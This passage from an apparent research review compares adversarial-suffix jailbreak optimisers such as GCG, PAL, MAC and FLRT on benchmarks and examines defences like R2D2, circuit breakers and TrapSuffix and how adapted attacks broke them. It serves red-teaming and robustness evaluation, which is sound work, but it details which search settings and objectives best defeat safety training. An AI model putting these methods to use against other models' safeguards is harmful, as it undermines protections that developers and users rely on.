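| | ADC | 96.2% | 32.6% | 11.1 |
| | ADC+ | 96.5% | 75.4% | 8.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99.4% | 90.6% | 3.0 |
| | ADC | 99.8% | 99.0% | 2.3 |
| | ADC+ | 99.8% | 100.0% | 1.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | GCG | 98.1% | 52.4% | 13.2 |
| | ADC | 99.8% | 92.9% | 7.9 |
| | ADC+ | 98.8% | 98.4% | 6.1 |

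Time falls further than compute because the searches stop once they succeed, and ADC usually succeeds sooner.

ADC did worse than GCG only on the exact strings for Llama-2. ADC makes slow progress once the loss is low, because its steps stay large. Adding 100 steps of ordinary token swaps raised its success rate from 32.6% to 75.4%. Blending seems good for finding a promising region that GCG can then search more finely.

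ADC's result on Llama-2 weakens the case that FLRT needed its edits to beat GCG. ADC beat GCG by about as much as FLRT did, with a suffix that stayed at 20 tokens. The two experiments used different judges, and FLRT had the harder task of also keeping its text fluent. But a search can evidently close most of the gap between GCG and FLRT without changing the suffix's length.

### Many short runs instead of a long one

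A GCG run follows a single suffix, so an unlucky start can waste the whole run. Xiao and colleagues spread the work over several runs. Their method, BOSS, adds a layer on top of GCG or one of its successors and keeps the total at 500 updates:

1. Run the attack ten times, for 30 updates each.
2. Pick the four most promising suffixes.
3. Continue each of the four for 50 more updates.
4. Choose the best suffix from the ten early ones and the four continued ones.

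The searches look for a universal suffix on 20 training requests, and BOSS doesn't choose among the results by average loss alone. It first favours suffixes that bring the loss below a threshold on as many requests as possible. It then ranks these by

score = 0.45 · (average loss) + 0.20 · (average loss on the hardest half),

after rescaling both losses to run from 0 to 1 within the set of suffixes.

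Suppose one suffix has losses of 0.6, 0.6, 3.0 and 3.0 on four recipe requests, and another has 1.7, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.9. Both average 1.8. The hardest half averages 3.0 for the first suffix and 1.9 for the second, so BOSS ranks the second higher if both pass the threshold check.

On Llama-2-7B, BOSS raised GCG's success on test requests from 43.7% to 78.7%. Average success on seven other models, which were not used in the search, rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. BOSS improved I-GCG by similar amounts, from 29.8% to 66.8% on Llama-2 and from 52.7% to 69.3% on the others. These figures are averages over three repetitions. The prompts also told the model how to begin its answer, which probably helped every attack, so the percentages are best compared with one another, not with results from other experiments.

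The selection rule accounts for much of the gain. GCG reached 55.0% on Llama-2 when Xiao and colleagues used their own rule to pick the four suffixes to continue and average loss to pick the final one. It reached 65.2% when they swapped the two rules. They did not report the same ten runs with average loss at both stages, which would have isolated the effect of starting several times. With updates fixed at 500, several starting runs generally transferred better than one, and about ten often gave the best results.

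This can be consistent with Menon and Cheng's finding that successful GCG runs were still improving near the end. A run can improve steadily and still end with a worse result than another run would reach. BOSS also gives the suffixes it selects 80 updates in all, not just 30.

BOSS also cut GCG's search time from 471 minutes to 195. Equal numbers of updates should take about equal time, so this saving must come from how the program ran the searches, although the paper's description suggests that BOSS did less work. With a second source model, Yi-1.5-9B, BOSS also raised GCG's average transfer, from 43.1% to 63.4%. But the caption to those results describes the standard deviations as placeholders, so the margin of error is unknown.

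### Claudini: forcing random tokens

Each of these attacks beat GCG in at least one experiment by its own developers. But the developers used different models, targets and amounts of compute, and few of them tuned GCG as carefully as their own method. *Claudini*, which appeared in March 2026 and has since been revised, compares 33 published methods on the same test.

Each attack searches for a 15-token suffix that makes the model produce ten tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The prompt contains no request, so there is no refusal to overcome. Random targets remove many shortcuts, such as relying on the model to complete a familiar sentence, so the search has to control each token. Every attack gets 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The score is the average loss over the ten tokens, where lower is better, measured on targets that weren't used to develop the attacks.

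The benchmark also removes parts that developers added specifically for jailbreaking, such as penalties for refusals or extra weight on the word "Sure". It then tunes the settings of 25 methods by automated search, with 100 trials each on Qwen-2.5-7B, and tests the 12 best again. Averaged over five models, the losses include:

| Attack | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| GCG with LSGM | 3.23 | 2.97 |
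| TAO-Attack | 3.26 | 3.46 |
| MAC | 3.85 | 2.74 |
| I-GCG (several swaps) | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Probe Sampling | 4.10 | – |
| GCG | 4.43 | 3.26 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.03 |
| GCG++ | 6.83 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 9.24 | – |
| Faster-GCG | 10.83 | – |
| BEAST | 13.58 | – |

The best method with default settings, LSGM, changes how GCG computes its gradient. Each layer of the model adds its output to its input, so the gradient flows back both directly and through the layer's own computation. LSGM scales down the gradient through the layer's computation, so the direct path contributes more. LSGM's developers called their attack I-GCG, the same name Jia and colleagues gave their several-swaps attack. *Claudini* uses I-GCG for the LSGM developers' attack and MC-GCG for the one by Jia and colleagues.

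A loss of 4.43 per token corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token, and a loss of 3.23 to about 4%. Both probabilities are far too low for the model to produce ten random tokens in a row. The benchmark therefore measures how much progress an attack makes on a very hard problem, not how often it succeeds.

Tuning lowered GCG's loss to 3.26, almost level with the best successor at its default settings. An improvement published against default GCG may therefore be no larger than the gain from briefly tuning GCG. After tuning, MAC still beat GCG with a loss of 2.74, and another version of the LSGM attack had the lowest tuned loss, 2.51. Combining several swaps barely helped once both attacks had good settings, lowering the loss only from 3.26 to 3.20.

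Settings tuned on one model can fail on another. Tuning ADC on Qwen-2.5-7B lowered its loss on that model from 8.62 to 5.24 but raised its loss on Llama-2-7B from 6.63 to 10.89. With default settings, ADC had by far the lowest loss of the published attacks on Gemma-2-2B, at 0.27 compared with 1.78 for GCG, so its results vary much more between models than its average suggests.

*Claudini*'s way of counting operations also puts ADC at a disadvantage. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes, a rule of thumb from model training, where the backward pass computes gradients for the weights as well. Hu and colleagues count a step of ADC as three forward passes, but the benchmark counts it as four, so ADC gets a quarter fewer steps for the same compute. This makes little difference to GCG, which uses nearly all its compute on forward passes.

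GCG's loss was less than half of AutoPrompt's with the same compute, which supports Zou and colleagues' claim that considering every position makes a large difference. Faster-GCG, which penalises tokens far from the current one, did much worse than GCG. TAO-Attack also tries to correct for distance and did much better, so a correction doesn't automatically help, even if the distortion is real.

BEAST is the method on the list most similar to FLRT, and it did poorly, with a loss of 13.58. *Claudini* ran it repeatedly until it had used its full budget, so unused compute doesn't explain the result. On Llama-2-7B, its loss was 11.34, worse than the 10.4 that a model would get by giving all 32,000 tokens the same probability. BEAST takes its tokens from the model's own predictions of plausible text, and plausible text is poor at making a model output ten unrelated tokens. BEAST can be more useful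 when the target is an ordinary sentence.

COLD-Attack came last, with a loss of 17.77, although it had roughly matched GCG when Guo and colleagues tested both on real requests to Llama-2. A ranking on random tokens is a good guide to how well a method optimises a difficult loss, but a much weaker one to how well it jailbreaks. *Claudini* makes the same point about methods that rely on fluency or other features of real requests.

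AI agents given this library of attacks produced better optimisers than any in the table, mostly by recombining parts of the existing ones.

### TROPT: ranking attacks on harmful requests

Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, built with their TROPT toolkit in June 2026, uses ordinary jailbreak targets. Fourteen optimisers each search for a 20-token suffix that makes a model begin its answer with a given opening. Combining 15 requests, four models and three random seeds gives 180 tasks. The models are newer than Llama-2 and range from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemma-4-26B. Each run is limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, roughly what a full GCG run uses on these models.

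The benchmark reports ranks because losses vary so much between tasks. For each task, the optimiser with the lowest loss gets rank 1 and the one with the highest gets rank 14. The mean rank is the average over all tasks, so 14 equally good optimisers would each have a mean rank of about 7.5.

Suppose there were only three attacks and three tasks, with these losses and, in brackets, ranks:

| Attack | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean loss | Mean rank |
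|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 (1) | 0.3 (1) | 6.0 (3) | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| B | 0.4 (2) | 0.5 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 0.63 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.6 (3) | 0.9 (3) | 1.5 (2) | 1.00 | 2.67 |

Attack A has by far the highest mean loss because of one bad run, but it ties for the best mean rank. Averaging ranks prevents a single task from determining the result, but it discards the size of each win.

To judge whether a gap in mean rank could be chance, Ben-Tov and Sharif use the Nemenyi test. With K optimisers and N tasks, two mean ranks differ significantly if the gap exceeds

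CD = q · √(K(K + 1) / 6N),

where q comes from a statistical table and is about 3.35 for 14 optimisers at the 5% level. With N = 180, the critical difference is 1.48.

The table shows four of the optimisers. The number of steps is an estimate for a model with 8 billion parameters that processes 100 tokens per pass.

| Optimiser | Candidates per step | Steps within the budget | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
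| PAL | 128 | about 1,400 | about 3 |
| MAC | 256 | about 720 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | 512 | about 360 | about 4.5 |
| RAL (no gradient) | 32 | about 5,900 | about 5 |

PAL was only just significantly better than GCG. MAC was not significantly better than GCG, nor significantly different from PAL. HotFlip, which makes the swap with the best gradient estimate without measuring any losses, came last by a significant margin. GBDA, PEZ and BEAST also did poorly.

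The test treats the 180 tasks as independent, but they repeat the same 15 requests on four models. The true margin of error is therefore probably larger, which makes PAL's narrow lead over GCG less certain. But PAL also ranked first when Ben-Tov and Sharif cut the budget to a third, a tenth and a thirtieth. In a separate test of getting planted passages to appear in document searches, PAL (2.31) and MAC (2.48) again did better than GCG (3.14), although those gaps were not significant.

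PAL and MAC both use smaller batches than GCG, so they take more steps for the same compute. Thompson and Sklar had noticed the same advantage in FLRT, which tests only 16 candidates per step. GCG may therefore be able to get some of this benefit by changing only its batch size. But changes to GCG's sampling do not always help. GCG++, another variant from the paper that introduced PAL, did worse than GCG in *Claudini*.

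RAL, the version of PAL without a gradient, also measured a quarter as many candidates per step as PAL, so the gradient may not be the only reason for the gap between them. RAL still did about as well as GCG by taking many more steps. An attacker who can measure a target's loss but can't compute gradients is at less of a disadvantage than GCG's design suggests.

Optimisers with better mean ranks also produced more harmful answers, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A lower loss was therefore a good sign of a better jailbreak when comparing whole optimisers. The model sometimes still refuses when a single suffix has a low loss, but averaging over 180 runs smooths out those cases.

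Ben-Tov and Sharif have turned the benchmark into an open online leaderboard and added their own method, McPAL, which adds MAC's momentum to PAL. McPAL has the best mean rank, 3.26, but its lead over PAL (3.49) and MAC (4.03) is not significant. PAL's mean rank rose from about 3 only because the leaderboard gained another strong competitor, so mean ranks from different versions of the leaderboard aren't directly comparable.

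### FLRT's objective without its edits

Besides the optimiser, an attack has an objective, a target and a prompt around the suffix. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested these three parts in a separate experiment on Gemma-3-12B, with MAC as the optimiser throughout. They scored suffixes by universality, the average harmfulness of the model's answers when a suffix is added to 100 new requests.

FLRT's student-teacher idea, which uses a compliant copy of the model, was among the changes that helped. Here the copy was made by changing Gemma's internal activations to suppress refusal, whereas FLRT used further training. Forcing the first 20 tokens of the copy's answer (a "jailbroken target") and matching the copy's predictions (a "jailbroken teacher") each raised the median universality to more than 1.5 times that of the usual opening.

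FLRT's clamp, which stops rewarding a token once its probability reaches 60%, gave a more mixed result. It slightly lowered universality for suffixes optimised on one request, but raised the median to about 1.5 times the standard level for suffixes optimised on ten requests together. This makes sense if the clamp mainly keeps the search from concentrating on easy requests, a problem that Xiao and colleagues address by looking at the hardest half. With ten requests, the jailbroken targets did better still, at about 2.9 times the standard median.

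Most other changes to the loss made little difference for single requests. Adding a term that steers the model's internal state away from refusal helped only slightly, and adding one that draws attention to the suffix did not help. Starting the search from a handwritten instruction instead of random tokens more than doubled the median, but results varied widely between runs.

A long handwritten template from earlier work by Andriushchenko and colleagues beat everything else on this model, mostly because of the template's wording rather than the suffix search. With 20 exclamation marks in place of an optimised suffix, the template scored 72%, compared with 2% for the exclamation marks alone. In the single-request tests, optimising the suffix inside the template added at most about six points.

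### No insertions or deletions in either benchmark

Both benchmarks compare optimisers under equal conditions, including equal suffix length. *Claudini* disables Mask-GCG's deletions and moves SlotGCG's tokens out of the request and into an ordinary suffix. BEAST grows its suffix in both benchmarks, but only by appending tokens until it reaches the required length. TROPT includes FLRT's teacher-matching loss but not the search that inserts and deletes tokens, and *Claudini*'s 33 methods do not include FLRT.

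Fixing the suffix length makes sense because a longer suffix gives an attack more tokens to optimize. A FLOPs budget already offsets some of that advantage, since every token the model reads counts toward the budget. A benchmark could also set a maximum length and accept suffixes of any length up to it. Ben-Tov and Sharif's definition of the problem allows this, because it covers a search over any permitted set of texts, including a set with a length limit instead of a fixed length.

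The published version of FLRT would not be the best entry for such a test, because it has a fluency penalty that the other optimisers lack and takes its tokens from a language model. On random targets, taking tokens from a language model could hurt FLRT as badly as it seems to have hurt BEAST, and the result would not show the effect of insertion and deletion. A fairer test would let PAL or MAC insert and delete tokens within a 20-token limit and compare the result with the unmodified optimiser, since it is now possible to beat GCG at equal compute without insertion or deletion.

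## What the choice of attack does to claims of robustness

Developers often support a claim of robustness by running GCG against their defence and reporting a low success rate. A successful attack proves that a working prompt exists, but a search with particular settings can miss prompts that would work. A failed attack is therefore stronger evidence of robustness when the search reliably finds working prompts where they exist.

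Suppose there is a 50% chance that some suffix would get a model to give the pancake recipe. In Carlini and colleagues' puzzles from 2023, ARCA solved only 11.1% of cases with a known solution. If a search with that success rate fails, the chance that a working suffix exists falls only to 47%. If a search that finds 90% of existing solutions fails, the chance falls to 9%.

### Training on GCG's strings

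R2D2, a defence that appeared with *HarmBench* in February 2024, trains a model to refuse when it reads strings that GCG has found. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one string on a data-centre graphics processor, which is too slow to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 strings and continues to improve them as the model changes. In each of 500 rounds, it picks eight strings, improves each with five GCG steps, and then trains the model to lower

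−log(1 − p(target opening)) − log p(refusal) + (loss on ordinary conversations).

The first term makes the target opening less likely, the second makes a fixed refusal more likely, and the third keeps the model useful. R2D2 resets a fifth of the pool every 50 rounds to keep the strings varied.

The natural comparison is Zephyr-7B, which has the same base model but no training to refuse. The table gives success rates in per cent. AutoDAN here means the attack that evolves handwritten prompts, not the one that generates a suffix from left to right.

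| Attack | Source of the text | Zephyr-7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | token swaps | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt | token swaps | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| GBDA | blends of tokens | 62.8 | 0.2 |
| AutoDAN | evolved handwritten prompts | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | a language model | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | a language model | 66.5 | 60.8 |

R2D2 gave strong protection against every fixed-length token search, including some it hadn't trained on, but little against prompts written by a language model. On the 200 requests most like AdvBench's, GCG succeeded on none and TAP on 76.5%, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have reported a perfect defence.

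The R2D2 model also complied with 14.2% of requests that had no attack text, compared with 5.5% of requests with a GCG suffix. Part of what it learned seems to be to refuse anything that looks like GCG's output. None of the attacks in the comparison inserts and deletes single tokens, so these results don't show how well R2D2 would resist edit-based search. FLRT would have been an informative test, but it appeared five months later.

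### Circuit breakers and the replies to them

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to make a defence that doesn't depend on the attack. (Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG.) Their method changes what happens inside the model while it writes a forbidden answer, whatever prompt led to that answer. Let r be the original model's internal activations on a piece of text and r′ those of the model in training. On forbidden answers, the training lowers

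max(0, cos(r, r′)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. On ordinary conversations, it lowers the distance ‖r − r′‖ instead. A model that starts to give the pancake recipe should therefore lose its thread, while its other answers stay the same.

Circuit breakers reduced GCG's success rate from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 88.7% to 11.2% on Mistral-7B. The evaluation also covered eight other attacks, and circuit breakers gave broader protection than R2D2. PAIR succeeded on 23.3% of requests to Mistral-7B with circuit breakers, compared with 59.9% for the R2D2 model in the same test.

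Two replies followed in July 2024. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated one of the original tests, an attack that optimises a soft prompt. They changed these settings without tuning them further:

| Soft-prompt attack | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| New optimiser and starting text | 57.2% | 51.7% |
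| Also sampling 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, a request counts as broken if any of its 20 answers was harmful, which is more generous to the attack than judging one answer. The same attack also reached 100% on three ordinary models, so the weakness was not specific to circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler use the attack as a sanity check because a search that can choose any vectors should succeed, so a low success rate is a reason to suspect the test.

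The other reply, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, came from FLRT's developers and used real text. They found the defended model moderately vulnerable when they replaced GCG's usual target opening with a different one, and highly vulnerable to FLRT's activation-matching objective, even when the attack text had to be fluent. They also found that the defense raised the share of harmless prompts the model refused from 4% to 38.5% on one large test set. Zou and colleagues had missed this increase in their original evaluation, which showed almost no loss on general benchmarks.

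FLRT differs from GCG in more than its objective. In February 2025, Geisler and colleagues changed only the objective, keeping GCG's token swaps but rewarding any harmful answer the model was likely to give instead of one fixed opening. Success against circuit breakers on Llama-3-8B rose from 2% to 50%. Some of the gain may come from the extra compute their version uses at each step to score each candidate on several answers. But GCG's original failure against this defence evidently had a lot to do with its objective, and the search didn't need insertions or deletions to get past 2%.

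Other defences show the same pattern. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the majority had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

### TrapSuffix: no successes in 4,000 steps

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, designed a defence specifically against suffix searches. They choose 100 "trap" tokens that are rare in ordinary text, then fine-tune the model so that a suffix containing one scores well in the search but tends to produce a harmless answer. The search should then either end on a suffix that fails or find one that works but contains a trap token, which the developer can recognise.

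Du and colleagues ran five attacks on 100 requests to each of three models, for 1,500 attempts. Without the defence, the average success rate was 53%. With it, the attacks produced 124 jailbreaks, or 8.3%, but 109 of these contained a trap token. They count only the other 15 as successes, which gives a rate of 1%. (Their abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently because it treats the fraction 0.01 as a percentage.) The reduction is large by either count, but a jailbreak that contains a trap token still gives the user the forbidden answer unless the developer checks for trap tokens before sending the reply.

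An attacker using GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B with full knowledge of the defence's trap tokens had no successes after 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 steps. However, the average loss was still falling slowly, from 1.19 to 0.95.

The longest run, at 4,000 steps, is less demanding than its length suggests. Du and colleagues set GCG to test 64 candidates per step, an eighth of the original number. If they kept that setting for the longest run, it tested 256,000 candidates, as many as an ordinary GCG run tests in 500 steps.

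GCG was also one of the weaker attacks on this model before the defence:

| Attack on undefended Qwen-2.5-7B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| JSAA (random search by Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 94% |
| Transfer (a GCG variant designed for transfer) | 89% |
| AutoDAN | 61% |
| GCG | 28% |
| Probe Sampling | 21% |

In a smaller experiment with 25 requests, GCG succeeded on four without the defence and none with it. If the defence did nothing, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The main test, with 100 requests, is much stronger evidence that TrapSuffix stops ordinary GCG on Qwen. The tests with informed attackers, however, could have shown only a small difference.

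Du and colleagues went beyond GCG's token replacements in the main test by including AutoDAN, which rewrites whole prompts. But they used only GCG for the informed attacker, and tried neither FLRT nor BEAST. Part of the training gives trap tokens the best gradient scores in the vocabulary, and GCG builds its shortlists from those scores. The 0% result is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a search that proposes tokens in another way.

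### Does robustness grow with model size?

The choice of attack can also change the apparent effect of a model's size. HarmBench includes three sizes of Llama-2, with these success rates in per cent:

| Attack | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, one suffix per request | 32.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| GCG, universal suffix | 21.2 | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| PAIR | 9.3 | 15.0 | 14.5 |

Ordinary GCG shows no clear trend between model size and robustness. The universal version makes the larger models look more robust, and PAIR makes the smallest one look most robust. Across six model families and four attacks, HarmBench found no correlation between size and robustness within a family, but large differences between families. Differences between developers could therefore explain why GCG did worse on the larger models that Tan and colleagues tested.

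In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied model size more systematically. They mostly attacked classifiers, whose outputs can be scored without a judge because each example has a correct label. They counted only examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack. Their models ranged from 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, and they used GCG, BEAST and a baseline that tries random tokens.

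Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. BEAST and random tokens gave similarly mixed results, so the conclusion is more convincing than if it relied on GCG alone. Larger chat models refused harmful requests more reliably under GCG, which Howe and colleagues attribute to safety training.

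They also compared the compute that attackers and defenders need. Suppose a defender spends D on training against attacks, and an attacker then needs A to reach a success rate of 2%. If

A ∝ Dˢ,

then doubling D multiplies A by 2ˢ. With s = 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only about 1.4 times as much compute after the defender doubles theirs. Howe and colleagues found an s below 1 at every model size they studied, so attackers gain when both sides double their spending. But attacks on larger models also needed more compute to begin with, and if that trend continues, defenders could eventually have the advantage.

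These estimates of A apply to particular attacks, and several newer optimisers beat GCG at equal compute. An attack twice as efficient at every size would halve A but leave s unchanged. The choice of attack therefore affects how much compute an attacker appears to need against a defence more than it affects the direction of the trend.

### The case for testing with GCG

GCG remains useful for comparing new defences with earlier ones because its code and settings are public and there are years of published results. Howe and colleagues chose simple, general attacks partly because one tailored to a particular model might produce trends that don't apply elsewhere. An attack adapted to each defence is a harder test, but it is a poor basis for ranking defences because each one faces a different attack.

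White-box tests also overstate what most attackers can do, because users of commercial chatbots don't have the weights. Schwinn and Geisler call soft-prompt attacks unrealistically strong for proprietary models and consider them mainly a threat to open ones. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless argue for assuming an attacker with plenty of compute, because they want to measure how strong the defence is, not the attacker's limits. Both kinds of test are reasonable, but estimating the risk from most attackers requires a test that limits the attacker to realistic access.

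A deployed system can also have protection outside the model. In Du and colleagues' comparison, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, two language models that screen messages or answers, cut the average attack success rate from 53% to 1% or less. A perplexity filter cut it only to 36%. The screening models added between 2 and 12 seconds per request and used roughly 16 to 29 gigabytes of memory. Du and colleagues tested informed attackers only against TrapSuffix, so the low figures for these filters may not hold against an attacker who adapts to them. Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks but not as a solution by themselves.

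### What a sound report should state

A report should give the judge's name and version, how often its verdicts match people's, and how much of each answer it receives. HarmBench tests judges on three kinds of difficult answer: refusals that turn into compliance, harmless paragraphs, and harmful answers to a different request. It also found that changing the length of the model's answers could shift success rates by up to 30% when the judge looks for set phrases, and it now fixes the length at 512 tokens.

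The report should describe the attack in the same detail, including the length limit, the compute in FLOPs and the starting string. Schwinn and Geisler's experiment suggests that the starting string can change the result. The report should also give the number of restarts and of answers sampled per request, since each restart or sample gives the attacker another chance.

More than one attack is necessary because a defence can change which attack is strongest. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of nine attacks on two Gemma models with a defence called rerouting. For each request, the researchers chose an attack either by its risk score before the defence or by the score that remained after it, then measured both choices on new answers:

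| Model | Attack chosen by | Risk before defence | Risk after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | score before | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 | score after | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 4 | score before | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 4 | score after | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Someone who tested Gemma 3 only with the attacks that looked strongest beforehand would have underestimated the remaining risk by about a third.

A sound test of robustness to token searches would include one search that only swaps tokens and another that also inserts and deletes them, with the same objective, length limit and compute. It would count a request as broken if either search succeeded. A developer could then claim, for example, "With at most 40 tokens of attack text, a starting string of exclamation marks and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per search, the two searches together broke 2 of 100 requests, according to a judge that agreed with human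 readers 92% of the time."
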